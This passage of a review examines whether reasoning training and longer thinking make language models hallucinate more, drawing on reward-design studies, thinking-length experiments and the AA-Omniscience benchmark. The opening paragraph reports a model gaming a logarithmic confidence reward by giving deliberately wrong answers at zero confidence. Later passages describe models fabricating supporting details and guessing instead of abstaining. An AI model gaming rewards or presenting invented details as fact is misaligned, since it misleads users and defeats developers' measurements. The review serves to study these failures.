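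If a logarithmic penalty replaced the squared one, the honest 30% answer would earn about −0.31 on average, so the model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. A model trained this way on a toy prediction task did that, and its accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy did not collapse when the same reward was used on ordinary factual questions.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

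| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On unfamiliar tests, the ordinary reward made the model more overconfident than before training, while the confidence reward made it much less overconfident. The extra reasoning about uncertainty wasn't the main cause of this difference. When the researchers asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on the original task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

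Accuracy on the training task hardly fell. The model always answered, so it never over-refused, but its share of wrong answers on that task was also no lower than under the ordinary reward. Whether it hallucinated less depends on whether a false answer given with 20% confidence counts as a statement presented as fact. A developer could use the confidence score to make the system abstain, by hiding any answer that scores below a chosen threshold.

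A version trained on mathematics did lose accuracy elsewhere. After a short stage of supervised fine-tuning and then training with the confidence reward, it scored 43.8% on five unfamiliar tests, compared with 52.5% under the ordinary reward. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer, much like the mismatches Yao and colleagues described. Adding one sentence of instructions raised its score to 49.8%. All the models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

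### Rewarding accuracy in long answers

A long answer can be partly true, so marking the whole answer right or wrong doesn't work. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a program that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against Google search results. On six tests, about 55% of the claims in R1's answers were unsupported, compared with 45% for V3. The reasoning model QwQ-32B was 13 points worse than Qwen2.5-32B. As before, the models in each pair differ in more than reasoning training.

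For their own training, Chen and colleagues proposed the reward

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

- *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total number of claims, so the first term measures precision.
- The second term rewards detail.
- *B* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. It discourages irrelevant answers.
- λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance.

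Rewarding precision alone favours answers that say less. An answer with nine supported claims out of nine scores 0.90, and one with 36 out of 40 scores 0.88. Adding a reward for detail with a weight of 0.1 reverses their order, but it also rewards correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, said it had few specifics, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

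The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of reasoning and then trained it with different weights:

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
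| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, with high detail weight | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The most precise version produced the answers that judges liked least. For their main result, Chen and colleagues used only two of the reward's three parts, precision and relevance, and set the weight on detail to zero. This made the model's answers slightly less precise and much less detailed than they could have been, but kept them on the subject. The model still made about half as many unsupported claims as the original model, and more supported ones.

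Here a conventional model learned to reason and hallucinated less. Its chains of thought grew sharply early in reinforcement learning and then levelled off. The study didn't train a version on the same prompts with an ordinary outcome reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new reward. It also tested only one size of model and relied on automatic checkers throughout, because human fact-checking costs about $4 per answer.

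### Comparing reasoning with a direct answer

A model may answer a question correctly without reasoning but get it wrong after reasoning. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with thinking switched off and on. Thinking corrected wrong answers on 11.7% of the questions and made right answers wrong on 7.5%. The pattern was similar for models from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

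Ordinary GRPO compares a chain of thought only with other chains, so it can't detect that the model would have done better without one. Wang and colleagues had the model answer each training question six times with thinking and twice without, and compared all eight attempts. If μ_T and μ_N are the average rewards with and without thinking, each attempt's reward is measured against

$$0.75\,\mu_T + 0.25\,\mu_N$$

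Suppose a right answer earns 1 and any other reply earns −1, and the model is right 40% of the time with thinking and 80% without. Its average reward is −0.2 with thinking and 0.6 without, so the baseline is 0 instead of −0.2. After thinking, a wrong answer falls 1.0 below the baseline instead of 0.8, and a right one rises 1.0 above it instead of 1.2, so training discourages thinking on that question without banning it.

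Average accuracy on six factual tests rose from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 27.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 22.8% to 25.5%, compared with 23.3%. Mathematics scores also improved slightly. But the method needed questions selected because thinking made a clear difference on them. With random questions, Qwen3-4B barely improved.

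Wang and colleagues made thinking somewhat less harmful, but the gains are much smaller than those from rewarding abstention. Qwen3-8B still got only 5.8% of SimpleQA questions right. The reward gives no credit for "I don't know", so it doesn't discourage guessing.

### Whether the results carry over to frontier models

The largest model in these training experiments was Llama-3.3-70B. Training it with the three-way reward cut its average share of wrong answers on the four *TruthRL* tests from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. On the same tests, o3 got about 67% right and 33% wrong, and GPT-5 got 65% right and 28% wrong. The retrained Llama gave fewer wrong answers than either OpenAI model, but both would still score higher if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one.

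The benefit was smaller for larger models. On CRAG with documents, the three-way reward cut wrong answers by 29 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 21 points for the 7-billion version and 9 points for the 32-billion version. All three ended with wrong-answer rates between 16% and 18%. The larger models improved less because they started with fewer errors. A frontier model might have even less to gain on questions of this difficulty, though it would have more to gain on harder ones.

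Checking facts at scale is a bigger obstacle. Chen and colleagues cut the time to check one answer from two minutes to under five seconds, but used 32 GPUs for the checking alone. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) objects that existing methods depend largely on external knowledge to detect hallucinations. A three-way reward needs only a reference answer, but a frontier model may face questions that no reference work answers. The collapse with the simple grading rule also shows how badly a poor grader can distort training.

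Developers also train frontier models for much longer and mostly on other tasks. The effect of rewarding abstention on a small set of factual questions might fade during long training on mathematics and code that rewards only answers. Two results suggest it needn't. Factual questions made up only about a fifth of Li and Ng's training data. And when Damani and colleagues trained a model entirely on mathematics, its calibration error on the five unfamiliar tests was 0.25 with the confidence reward and no fine-tuning, compared with 0.49 with the ordinary reward. But these runs were short, and none of the studies tested whether the benefit survives a large increase in reasoning training.

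OpenAI's commercial model gpt-5-thinking-mini offers some indirect support, because it reasons and still abstains often. But OpenAI hasn't published the reward it used, and the abstention may come from another part of the model's training. The ordinary reward produced the highest accuracy in the *TruthRL* experiments, so developers competing on accuracy have a reason to keep it.

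## Experiments that make the same model think longer

Researchers can also test a trained model by changing only how long it thinks. They ask it the same questions at several thinking lengths and compare the answers. The model's parameters and the facts stored in them stay the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of test-time compute. It can't show the effect of reasoning training, which ended before the experiment began.

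*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", points out that a limit on thinking tokens changes only the length of the thinking. An on/off switch or an effort setting can also change the template or instructions the model receives. A difference between low and high effort may therefore not come from length alone.

### Fourteen models at several thinking lengths

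OpenAI had shown that o1's mathematics scores rose with thinking time. To find out whether the same is true of factual recall, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models without search or documents. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA and 824 from FRAMES, a test whose questions require combining several facts. They lengthened the thinking in three ways:

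- For OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok-3 mini, they raised the effort setting from low to high.
- For Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, they raised the suggested number of thinking tokens, from as few as 256 to as many as 4,096.
- For Qwen3 and several R1 distillations, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking, up to 12 times.

The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of questions when given this instruction, so the researchers left it out for those two.

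Longer thinking did little to improve accuracy. o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low, and its accuracy hardly changed. The two Gemini models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA between 256 and 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smallest budget cut off their reasoning before it finished. They gained nothing more at 2,048.

The wrong-answer share moved much more. These are the clearest changes on SimpleQA:

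| Model | Change in wrong-answer share with longer thinking |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (an open OpenAI model) | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | up 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up more than 5 points |
| Grok-3 mini | down 4.4 points |
| R1 distillation of Qwen, 14 billion parameters | down more than 12 points |

Most of the other models showed no consistent trend.

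### Why false answers rose or fell

Zhao and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered falsely at one thinking length but not at another. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new false answers at high effort came from questions it had declined at low effort, and the rest replaced correct answers. Conversely, when Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer, it abstained 93.1% of the time and answered correctly otherwise. Thinking longer mostly changed whether these models answered and seldom changed what they could recall.

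Longer thinking can turn false answers into correct ones when a question requires some working out. One FRAMES question asks who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got as far as the new birth year, 1958, and then answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Across FRAMES, 71.5% of the false answers that the model avoided with the larger budget became correct.

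The results also depended on the instruction to answer only when sure. Without it, the wrong-answer share on SimpleQA exceeded 70% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90% for Qwen3-8B. Longer thinking didn't consistently raise or lower that share, presumably because few abstentions were left to turn into guesses. The large increases in the table therefore occurred in models that had been abstaining on many questions, as a cautious user would want.

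One example suggests how longer reasoning can turn doubt into an answer. The model gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. At low effort, it considered several years, wrote that it was uncertain, and answered that it didn't know. At high effort, it considered more years, including "maybe in 2005". It then wrote that it recalled reading about an award in 2005, and described an imagined CV that listed one. Its final answer was wrong, though it wrote that it was "fairly sure".

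Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because the model invented details that supported its first guess. They also found that the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the model apparently wrote more text before reaching its wrong answer, although Zhao and colleagues describe the answer as appearing earlier. The model then apparently spent most of the chain returning to that answer.

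Extra compute instead reduced wrong answers when the researchers spent it on separate attempts. They had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the most common reply. If a model abstains in six attempts and guesses in nine, but names no single date more than three times, "I don't know" is the most common reply. The share of wrong answers fell for all five models, by 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most of the avoided errors became abstentions. So more test-time compute can raise or lower hallucination in the same model, depending on how the developer uses it.

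### Whether thinking can add knowledge

To explain why accuracy barely improved, Zhao and colleagues use a theorem from information theory. It applies most directly to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The argument has four steps:

1. Training leaves some amount of information about the correct answer, *A*, in the model, *M*. The amount may be zero.
2. The model writes a chain of thought, *T*. Without search or tools, everything in *T* comes from the question, the model and chance.
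3. The final answer, *R*, depends only on the question and *T*.
4. No step consults the outside world, so each one can lose information about *A* but can't add any.

The result is called the data-processing inequality:

$$I(A;R) \le I(A;T) \le I(A;M)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, once the question is given. A second theorem, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy. If there are *m* equally likely answers, then

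$$\Pr(R \ne A) \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;M) + \ln 2}{\ln m}$$

For a birthday, *m* is 365. If the model has no information about the date, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 0.69/5.90, or about 88%, however long the model thinks. (A random guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose.) If the model has stored the date completely, *I*(*A*;*M*) equals ln 365, the right-hand side falls below zero, and the formula sets no minimum.

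The theorem is sound, but it limits what thinking can achieve only when the model lacks the fact. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that thinking can help when a model has the information but doesn't use it when answering quickly. The theorem also counts an abstention as a failure to give the right answer, so it can't be used to predict whether replies that aren't correct will be false answers or abstentions. Predicting that requires the evidence about willingness to answer.

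### Recalling facts the model has stored

Thinking could improve factual answers if models often hold facts that they can't immediately produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model, without thinking, could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it. The questions ran in both directions, so a model had to say, for example, where Oasis played their first gig and also which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

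GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with it. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't directly recall, and no more than about 20% of those it hadn't stored, as we would expect if thinking mainly helps retrieval. Thinking helped most with obscure facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for the least-visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most popular.

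The definitions exaggerate the gap between storing and knowing, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to count as storing a fact but four out of four to count as knowing it. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would appear to store 99% of the facts and know 66%. The comparison between thinking and not thinking is more reliable, since it uses the same four questions both times. But Calderon and colleagues left abstentions out of their scores, so their results don't show whether a model that recalls more facts by thinking also guesses more.

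*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with thinking on and off. On two closed-book tests, all three were more likely to find the right answer with thinking on, whether they had one attempt or up to 100. To investigate how thinking helps, the researchers then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with this filler and 27.9% with ordinary thinking. Much of the gain on a first attempt therefore seems to come from the additional computation rather than the content of the text.

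On the same test, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. This may help explain why Zhao and colleagues saw accuracy level off after the shortest thinking lengths.

The content of the chain also matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and got the answer. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts from such chains, removed any statement of the answer, and gave them to the model with thinking switched off. The model did much better with these facts than with meaningless text of the same length.

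The model can also recall false facts while reasoning. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of chains with only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared chains for the same question. Yu and colleagues caution that this is an association. To show that a false fact causes a false answer, researchers would have to insert one into a chain and see what changes.

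Current models may not use thinking as well as they could to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt, in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's recall on two factual tests by 1.1 and 1.3 points. The same instruction didn't help on mathematics, presumably because the model already reasons well there, having been rewarded for it in training.

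### Thinking off, on and turned up

Zhao and colleagues also ran six models with thinking switched off (or set to a minimum, for GPT-5) and compared them with the same models thinking briefly. The table gives their SimpleQA results. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55% → 44% | 55% → 26% |
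| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 3% → 37% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58% → 30% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 40% → 28% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19% → 67% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47% → 64% | 92% → 91% |

A little thinking reduced the wrong-answer share in four models and raised it in two. The two Qwen models got slightly fewer questions right but abstained on many more, which shows that thinking can help without improving recall. GPT-5 improved in every respect, answering more questions and getting far more of them right.

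Together with the earlier results, these show that the first few hundred tokens of thinking and the next few thousand can have opposite effects. GPT-5's wrong-answer share fell from 24.5% with minimal thinking to 14.9% at low effort, then rose 9 points at high effort, back to about where it started. GPT-5 mini's fell from 82.4% to 40.6%, then rose to about 56%. A study that compared only no thinking with high effort would have missed both changes.

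Other studies have looked at questions that a model should decline to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off the thinking of one model, s1.1, at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More thinking made it more accurate on answerable questions but worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. They changed only the token limit, so a different template can't explain the result.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models on 300 questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after their training data ended. When 13 models answered from memory, turning thinking on significantly reduced how often eight of them correctly abstained, by 14 percentage points on average, and significantly increased it in none. In most of the cases where a model no longer abstained, it denied that the feature existed. Copper horse armour provides 4 points of protection, but when Qwen3-32B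 was given some older wiki pages and asked about it, the model replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide no protection.

A false denial of this kind counts as a hallucination. But Thakur and colleagues report that counting denials as abstentions changes their finding about thinking. A grader who marks "there is no such thing" as a refusal to answer could conclude from the same replies that thinking does no harm.

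### Tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer thinking can also produce false answers even when the prompt contains everything the model needs. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find such cases. In the simplest, the model has to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant probabilities or computer code.

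Some runs asked the model for a particular amount of reasoning, while others let it choose, collected five replies to each question and ranked them by length. When the prompt included irrelevant probabilities as a distraction, Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as the reasoning grew. In its chains of thought, it repeatedly returned to those numbers. When the prompt contained five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest replies to 30% on its longest.

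R1's result is weaker evidence than Claude's that length causes errors. The fall appeared in both sets of runs for Claude, but for R1 it appeared only when the model set its own length. In that case, a model that is already failing on a problem may write more as a result.

OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted these distractions, but it often tried to solve a famous puzzle when the prompt only imitated one and asked something trivial, such as how many rooms there were in a description that began "In a room". It did better when the researchers added more irrelevant text, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

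In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Giving the model a few worked examples largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures. On standard arithmetic tests, they found that models stayed highly accurate as they reasoned longer.

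*Lost in the Noise* (2026) extended the work to four existing benchmarks. Longer replies were less accurate on two and more accurate on the other two. With misleading passages added to the prompt, longer replies were less accurate on all four. This experiment also ranked replies by length, so it has the same weakness as the R1 result. Still, the result gives users a reason to keep irrelevant material out of a long prompt.

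### Image-reading models that lose sight of the picture

In models that read images, the chain of thought itself can be the distraction. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on tests of what a picture shows. The researchers also measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the next token. As chains grew longer, the models gave less weight to the image and more to the words of the instruction. In one example, a model correctly identified a grey wall after reasoning for a normal length but got the question wrong after a longer chain.

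Liu, Xu and colleagues lengthened and shortened the models' reasoning chains, partly by adjusting the models' internal activity directly, and found that performance usually rose with length and then fell. Performance peaked at shorter lengths on questions about what was in a picture than on mathematics problems with diagrams, so no single length suited both.

They summarise this trade-off with a measure called RH-AUC. At each thinking length, a model gets a reasoning score *R* and a perception score *H*, where a higher *H* means fewer hallucinations. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 and sorting the pairs by *R*, they compute the area under the curve:

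$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_i \frac{R_{i+1}-R_i}{2}\,(H_{i+1}+H_i)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning score rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1 as it thinks longer. If its perception score falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0, the area is 0.5. If perception stays at 1 until the middle length and falls to 0 only at the longest, the area is 0.75, because the model can reason moderately well before its perception of the image gets worse.

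Larger models generally balanced the two better. The best comparison is Ocean-R1, whose developers trained two sizes on the same amounts of data. It scored 0.53 with 3 billion parameters and 0.63 with 7 billion. Among the other models, the scores of larger and smaller ones overlap more, and one with 7 billion parameters scored only 0.46, as low as any of the smaller ones.

However, RH-AUC is a poor guide to overall quality. ThinkLite-VL-7B was more accurate than OpenVLThinker-7B on both perception and reasoning, yet it had a lower RH-AUC (0.52 versus 0.54). The researchers also tested only models from the Qwen2.5-VL family and didn't retrain any of them, so other designs might lose less of the information in the image.

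### Results from newer models

More thinking also did little to improve factual recall in tests of 2026 models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compared low and medium effort settings in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. The largest GPT-5.4 model scored 0.45 on factual questions at both settings, and the largest Gemini 3 model scored 0.65 at low and 0.64 at medium.

The same study asked the models to judge whether claims were true. At medium effort, the mid-sized GPT-5.4 model accepted 91% of true claims, up from 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones, down from 54%. More thinking had made it more likely to accept both true and false claims. The effect was much smaller in Gemini 3. The GPT-5.4 result resembles what gpt-oss-20b did with its own guess about Mylopoulos, but it is better evidence because it comes from many claims rather than a single chain of thought.

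*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that don't exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in conventional ones, but no increase with a larger thinking budget. gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low, whereas in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 points between low and high effort. Extra thinking might help a model recognise an invented name but not check a half-remembered date, which could explain the difference. At medium and high effort, gpt-oss-20b also often ran out of space before finishing, which makes the rates harder to compare.

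Higher effort did help with references to academic work. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) had the model suggest references for 1,000 papers at low and high effort. The average share of references they could match to a real publication rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort, so the share they couldn't match fell by almost a third.

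In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) show how an overall hallucination rate can hide opposite effects of thinking. They described small simulated worlds to models and asked questions about them, while a program tracked the true state. The table gives the share of false answers in worlds laid out on a grid, with thinking off and on.

| Model | All questions | What is visible now | What an action would cause |
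|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% → 6.4% | 3.7% → 1.7% | 20.1% → 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% → 7.7% | 2.8% → 1.1% | 19.7% → 24.0% |

Thinking cut errors about what was in view by more than half, but raised errors about consequences, such as what a fire or flood would do next, by 4 to 5 points. The overall error rate barely changed.

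## Independent tests across many models

Outside testers put the same questions to models from many companies, so their results show trends more clearly than reports from developers, who often switch tests between releases. But these comparisons can't separate the effect of reasoning training from the effects of other changes between models. On closed-book questions, the leading models of late 2026 give far fewer false answers than those of 2025. Results are more mixed when models summarise a text, write long answers with citations or use tools.

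### How AA-Omniscience tests recall

The largest ongoing comparison is AA-Omniscience, the closed-book benchmark from Artificial Analysis. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as an abstention.

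Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent built on GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources. They tried each question on models from several laboratories and kept a set that was hard for all of them, so the error rates are much higher than a user would see in everyday conversation. They acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might suit OpenAI's models, and that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. The net score hardly moved when they ran a sample of models ten times, so chance has little effect on it. They published only a tenth of the questions, to stop developers from training on the rest.

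The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so a model that declines every question scores zero. At the launch in November 2025, a score of zero would have placed fourth out of 36 models.

### The first results

Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. All the other models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The first two columns of figures below come from Jackson and colleagues. The other columns are calculated from those two, with partly correct answers left out.

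| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-when-not-right rate | Wrong-answer share | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate by the benchmark's own measure because it declined to answer so often. When it did answer, it was wrong more than half the time, about as often as GPT-5.

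Some of the launch results fit the worry that reasoning models hallucinate more. Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model from 2024, had a hallucination rate of 51% and a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer and larger reasoning model. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis's general index of capability but poorly on this test, because it guessed so often. However, GPT-5 also had a high rate when Jackson and colleagues set its reasoning to minimal, so if reasoning training had made it guess more, turning the reasoning down did not reverse the effect.

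### What changed within model families

A developer can change this behaviour quickly, as Google did between Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was reportedly 38 points lower, or about 50%. In April 2026, DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported a net score of 33 for a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a 50% hallucination rate, that score implies an accuracy of about 55%, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's.

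Per 100 questions, Google's newer model gave about 18 fewer wrong answers than its predecessor and about as many correct ones. It must have declined to answer, or answered only partially, where the older model guessed. Both are reasoning models, so a developer can evidently remove much of the guessing without giving up reasoning.

Comparisons that run to the end of 2026 span two versions of the test. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected others. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, with a median fall of 0.6, so scores for a minority of models must have fallen by considerably more. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and a difference of a few points between them means little, but the differences in wrong answers below are much larger.

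| Model | Version | Wrong-when-not-right rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | about 50% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 1.1 | 4% | 4% at most |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1 | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 1.1 | 59% | 31% at most |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 48% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 1.1 | about 57% | about 12% |

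The last column multiplies the rate by the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly. The result can't exceed the rate, so the limit for Gemini 4 Argon is the rate itself. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Fable 5.2 and therefore ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, so it must have answered at least 48% of questions correctly. The share Astra didn't answer correctly is therefore at most 52%, and 59% of 52% gives a limit of about 31%.

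In all three families, the share of questions answered wrongly fell substantially in about a year, while developers were scaling up reasoning. For closed-book recall, this is strong evidence against the forecast that hallucination would keep rising, but it is not strong evidence about the effect of reasoning training.

The rate that Artificial Analysis publishes would give a different impression of Anthropic's progress. It rose from 48% to about 57%, even though the share of wrong answers fell by more than half. Accuracy more than doubled, from 36% to 79%, which left far fewer questions in the rate's denominator, and those were presumably the hardest.

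### The leaders in late 2026

Which model did best on version 1.1 depended on the measure. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy and the highest net score, 67. Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, the same as Gemini 4 Argon's after rounding. LFM3-1.7B was next at 8%, although it has only 1.7 billion parameters.

Artificial Analysis reports that Fable got 79% of questions right and had a net score of 67, so it got 79 − 67 = 12% wrong. The remaining 9% were abstentions or partly correct answers. That means Fable answered wrongly on 12 of every 21 questions it didn't get right, a rate of about 57%. Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Fable was right on nearly four questions in five, but a reader who saw only the 57% might think it was wrong more often than not.

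A small model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. Suppose LFM3-1.7B answered 5% of questions correctly. A hallucination rate of 8% would apply to the other 95%, so the model would answer about 7.6% of all questions wrongly and abstain on most of the rest. It would give users wrong answers less often than Fable, but it would also rarely give them correct ones.

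Gemini 4 Carbon gives wrong answers to less than 4% of all questions, at most about a third of Fable's share. Three settings of Fable took the top places with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so Carbon's net score at medium effort can be no higher than 64. With a 4% rate of wrong answers, that means Carbon answered at most about 65% of questions correctly.

Whether a user should prefer Carbon depends on how harmful a mistake would be. With Carbon's accuracy at that limit, Fable leads by 67 to about 64 if a wrong answer cancels out one right answer, but Carbon leads by about 62 to 55 if a wrong answer cancels out two, as it might for someone checking a drug dose. If Carbon's accuracy is lower, the penalty for wrong answers would have to be larger for it to come out ahead.

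GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% shows that OpenAI had either made a different choice from Google or been less successful at the same one. OpenAI's models have tended to answer rather than say they don't know for some time. DeepLearning.AI reported in April that GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its peers, but also gave wrong answers more often and said it didn't know less often.

Artificial Analysis gives developers a reason to reduce guessing, as Kalai and colleagues had urged benchmark makers to do. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of version 5 of its general index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. But when a model learns answers to questions it used to decline, its hallucination rate rises, as model B's did in the earlier example, and the higher rate can lower its total score. If a model with Fable's results on 1,000 questions (790 right, 120 wrong and 90 declined)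 learns the answers to 10 of the questions it declined, its accuracy rises from 79% to 80% and its hallucination rate from 57% to 60%.

If the second component is 100% minus the rate, the accuracy component rises from 7.9 to 8.0 points and the second component falls from 2.14 to 2.00, so the total falls from 10.04 to 10.00. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because 10 more right answers always raise it.

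### Model size and reasoning effort

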